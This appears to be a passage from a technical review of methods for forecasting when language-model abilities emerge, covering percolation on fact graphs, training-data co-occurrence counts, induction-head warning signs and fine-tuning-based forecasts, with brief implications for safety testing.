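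The best test of percolation would use the invented language of Lubana and colleagues. The data crossed the percolation threshold at about step 130, but the networks improved only much later, perhaps because they hardly attended to the subject of the sentence. An experimenter could add a bonus to the subject's attention score, as Baherwani and colleagues did for the correct bits in the linear map. If accuracy then began to rise soon after step 130, and the step at which it rose scaled with the square root of the number of properties, percolation would set the earliest moment for the gain and slow attention would explain the delay. If accuracy still took thousands of steps to rise, slow attention could not be the main reason, and it would be very doubtful that networks can learn a link from seeing it once.

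## What must carry over for a toy threshold to forecast a large model?

Suppose a developer wants to use percolation to forecast when a language model will begin to infer facts that its training text never states. The forecast would be sound only if all of these were true:

- The ability depends on a structure in the data that the forecaster can name.
- The forecaster can measure that structure in the training text.
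- The forecaster knows how many exposures the model needs to learn one piece of it.
- The threshold still applies when words differ greatly in frequency, concepts overlap and training has several stages.
- The test detects the ability once the model has it.

The toy-model papers don't claim that all of this holds, and Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models.

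### Naming the structure and counting it

Copying repeated sequences is the best case for identifying the structure behind an ability, because researchers know two of the attention heads involved. Nobody has identified the parts behind most abilities that a developer would want to forecast. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) defines emergence as a system reorganising so that a shorter description, without the microscopic details, is enough to predict its future. A jump in a test score doesn't meet this demanding standard, because it doesn't provide such a description.

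Measuring a known structure in training data is practical. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text for about 10,000 names and terms, and counted how often two of them appeared in the same training sequence. The search took about a day on 900 processors. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* tracks how often five grammatical phenomena had appeared in a web corpus as training went on.

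These methods could produce a real version of the entity-property graph, at least for models with public training data. But a text can mention two names together without stating the relevant fact, and Merullo and colleagues chose their 25 relations in advance.

A forecaster would also have to separate the effect of connectivity from that of the amount of data, because both grow as training continues. Henry, Pradhan and Choukir (2026), in *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph*, faced the same problem when they used language models to diagnose faults in wireless networks and drew a graph of the evidence for each diagnosis. Diagnoses were more accurate when the evidence was better connected, with a correlation of up to 0.67, but no measure of connectivity helped predict accuracy once they controlled for the size of the traffic recording.

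### How many sightings make a link?

The square-root prediction assumes that a network learns a link from one sentence. Merullo and colleagues give a rough idea of how far real models may be from that. They looked for relations that a model represents linearly, meaning that one simple formula turns its internal representation of "Miles Davis" into the one for "trumpet" and does the same for other musicians and their instruments. Such formulas worked reliably once the pairs in a relation had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B.

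A model may recall a fact well before it represents the relation this neatly, so these counts could be far too high for a single link. But if learning a link did take anywhere near 1,000 appearances, percolation would hardly affect the timing. If all 162,000 possible pairs in one class of the toy language were equally common, the learned links would reach the percolation threshold when the average pair had appeared about 915 times, and by 1,100 appearances the network would have learned nearly every pair directly. The onset would then be almost proportional to the number of properties rather than to its square root.

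The learning rate and other training settings add to the uncertainty. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are much more sensitive than larger ones to these settings. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They couldn't see a scaling law with only four settings per model size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Lubana and colleagues used one learning rate and one batch size throughout, so the step at which their networks improved may partly reflect that choice.

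### What a few very common nodes do to the threshold

The formula 1/√(|E||K|) assumes that every entity is equally easy to reach, and uneven popularity lowers the threshold. The size of the effect is easiest to see in a network with only one kind of node. Let *k* be the number of links a node has when all links are present, and let angle brackets mean an average over nodes. The share of links that must be present is then, in the form that Henry and colleagues use,

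$$\varphi_c=\frac{\langle k\rangle}{\langle k^2\rangle-\langle k\rangle}$$

Compare two very large random networks with an average of ten links per node. In the even network, every node has ten. In the uneven one, 99% of the nodes have five links and 1% have 505. The average of *k*² is 100 in the even network and 2,575 in the uneven one, so the thresholds are 11.1% and 0.39%. The uneven network needs only about one twenty-eighth as many links. The size of the giant component shows what this early threshold is worth:

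| Share of links present | Even network: nodes in the giant component | Uneven network: nodes in the giant component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 0% | 9% |
| 11% | 0% | 31% |
| 22% | 87% | 60% |

The first large cluster in the uneven network contains mostly hubs and their neighbours. Rare nodes join slowly, and at 22% the even network is well ahead. A forecaster who applied the uniform formula to uneven data would therefore expect the first connections far too late and the rest of the network to follow too quickly. A model may gain the same ability at different times for famous people and obscure ones.

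In natural text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. If the number of links per entity followed the same pattern, the threshold would keep falling towards zero as the number of entities grew. In practice, the number of links probably levels off for very common entities, because there are eventually no new properties to link them to. Nobody appears to have measured the number of links per entity for a class of facts and compared the result with the onset of a capability.

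The best evidence on whether uneven frequencies matter for a real onset comes from Aoyama and colleagues, who trained small models on artificial text with different word distributions. When repetition was very frequent and reliable, induction heads formed under all three distributions, provided each word depended on the one before. When there was very little repetition, none formed. Near the boundary, induction heads formed only when word frequencies followed Zipf's law, each word depended on the one before, and the text contained groups of similar words. Word frequencies may therefore matter most near the threshold, where a forecast has to be accurate.

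### Overlapping concepts and later training

The classes in the toy language share no entities or properties. Dai and colleagues found some support for modeling real knowledge this way: a graph of facts that annotators had extracted from documents split clearly into several communities. But communities can still have links between them, and a single link is enough to merge two clusters in a percolation model. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* objects more broadly that theories of training either leave out how the data arise or simplify the data until they no longer resemble real text.

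Later training is a problem for forecasts because it often changes the data. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their architectures differ. Mid-training on selected problems breaks the same-data condition, and OLMo-2 responded differently to reinforcement learning after mid-training of this kind. An ability can also fade during training. In the smallest Pythia model tested in Howe (2026), *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the score for induction heads rose to 0.93 but had fallen to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

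A test can also miss the onset of an ability. In an example from Aoyama and colleagues, accuracy rose slightly later than more sensitive measures of copying. The delay can be much longer when ordinary prompts don't bring out an ability the model already has.

### What forecasters have tried

Lubana and colleagues suggest testing Pythia's checkpoints next, starting with abilities that require a model to acquire knowledge and combine it in new ways. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of percolation on them. The closest successes are forecasts of when induction appears, based on training settings or signs inside the network rather than a connectivity threshold. Aoyama and colleagues' formula uses only the batch size and sequence length, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed onsets.

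Howe forecast the remaining differences between seeds. In 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seed, the head that attends to the previous token formed about 975 steps before the network could copy. Howe turned this into a fixed rule that predicted a 300-step window for when copying would begin, then tested it on a wider model and on a new artificial language. Copying began within the window in 19 of 20 runs. A drop in training loss ranked the original runs equally well, but it gave only about 50 steps of warning.

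Howe then built a language in which attending to the previous token is useful for its own sake, and prevented copying from developing. The rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs. Requiring an early improvement in copying as well removed the false alarms. The gap of 975 steps wasn't fixed either, because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. The warning sign did appear at a fairly constant proportion of the time to onset, about 84%, so a sign at step 10,000 would mean an onset near step 11,900. This is a real forecast, but it covers one well-understood ability in tiny models and gives short notice.

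Howe also found that the previous-token head appeared before copying in seven public series of Pythia and OLMo models. Those series have one run per configuration, so they can't show whether the rule predicts differences between seeds. The ten-seed Pythia runs would not help much with induction, because their checkpoints are about 500 steps apart near its onset.

### Forecasting by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, avoid the need for a theory of the data. Their method starts from the observation that fine-tuning on a task makes weaker models succeed at it, and that more fine-tuning examples move the onset to still weaker models. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and modelled accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss falls to a value *E*, then rising in a straight line.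 With *D* fine-tuning examples, they found that

$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

where *k*, *α* and *C* are fitted constants. Extrapolating *D* down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

They checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on four benchmarks, and counted a forecast as correct if it was within 0.1 of the true loss at onset. With all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, the method succeeded on all four. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how far ahead it could work:

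| Benchmark | How much more training computation the first successful models had used |
|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, grammatical acceptability | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Four times the computation could mean a model with twice the parameters trained on twice the text. Snell and colleagues say this fourfold range falls far short of the 1,000-fold range OpenAI reported for abilities already visible in smaller models. The GSM8K result is also less reliable than it looks in the table, because one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

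Their most ambitious forecast was for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which every Llama 2 model scored close to zero. They predicted an onset at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but had no larger Llama 2 model to check it against. The predicted onset was at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. An error of 0.1, which they counted as a success elsewhere, would be two thirds of that gap.

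Later work has eased their worry that models with different architectures might have different abilities at the same loss. The 2025 finding cited by Lourie and colleagues suggests that their abilities are the same if the data are the same. But Lourie and colleagues also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss from small models, and they cite earlier evidence that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Berti and colleagues still consider it unclear whether fine-tuning unlocks an ability or speeds up its development.

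Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that a second series of models, trained on different text, would gain the MMLU ability at a higher loss on a shared test corpus. Their method required fine-tuning smaller models that had already been trained on that text. If the percolation account worked on natural text, a developer could instead estimate the effect of new data by counting links before training anything.

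### Consequences for safety testing

Lubana and colleagues cite regulation as one motive for their work, because risk-based rules depend on someone being able to anticipate what an AI system will be able to do. A reliable threshold would let a developer prepare tests and safeguards before a model crossed it. When data is uneven, the uniform formula predicts the first connections too late, which would give a false sense of safety about the most common entities. Baherwani and colleagues found that onset can vary widely between seeds, so even a data threshold from the right formula might give only the earliest point at which to expect the ability.

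Hidden capabilities affect how much a model's failure on a test should reassure anyone. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If the prompts would reveal it 90% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 9%. If they would reveal it only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%. Testers rarely know how likely their prompts are to reveal an ability, and trying more prompts of the same kind may not help if they all fail for the same reason.

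Fine-tuning is a stronger test, although success may mean that the model learned the ability during the test. The distinction matters less when a company releases the weights, because anyone with suitable examples can then repeat the fine-tuning, and an ability that is quick to teach is nearly as worrying as one that was already there. In that case, a forecast based on ordinary prompts would place the ability too late in training, because Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuned models succeed at a higher pretraining loss, and therefore earlier in training, than models that are only prompted.
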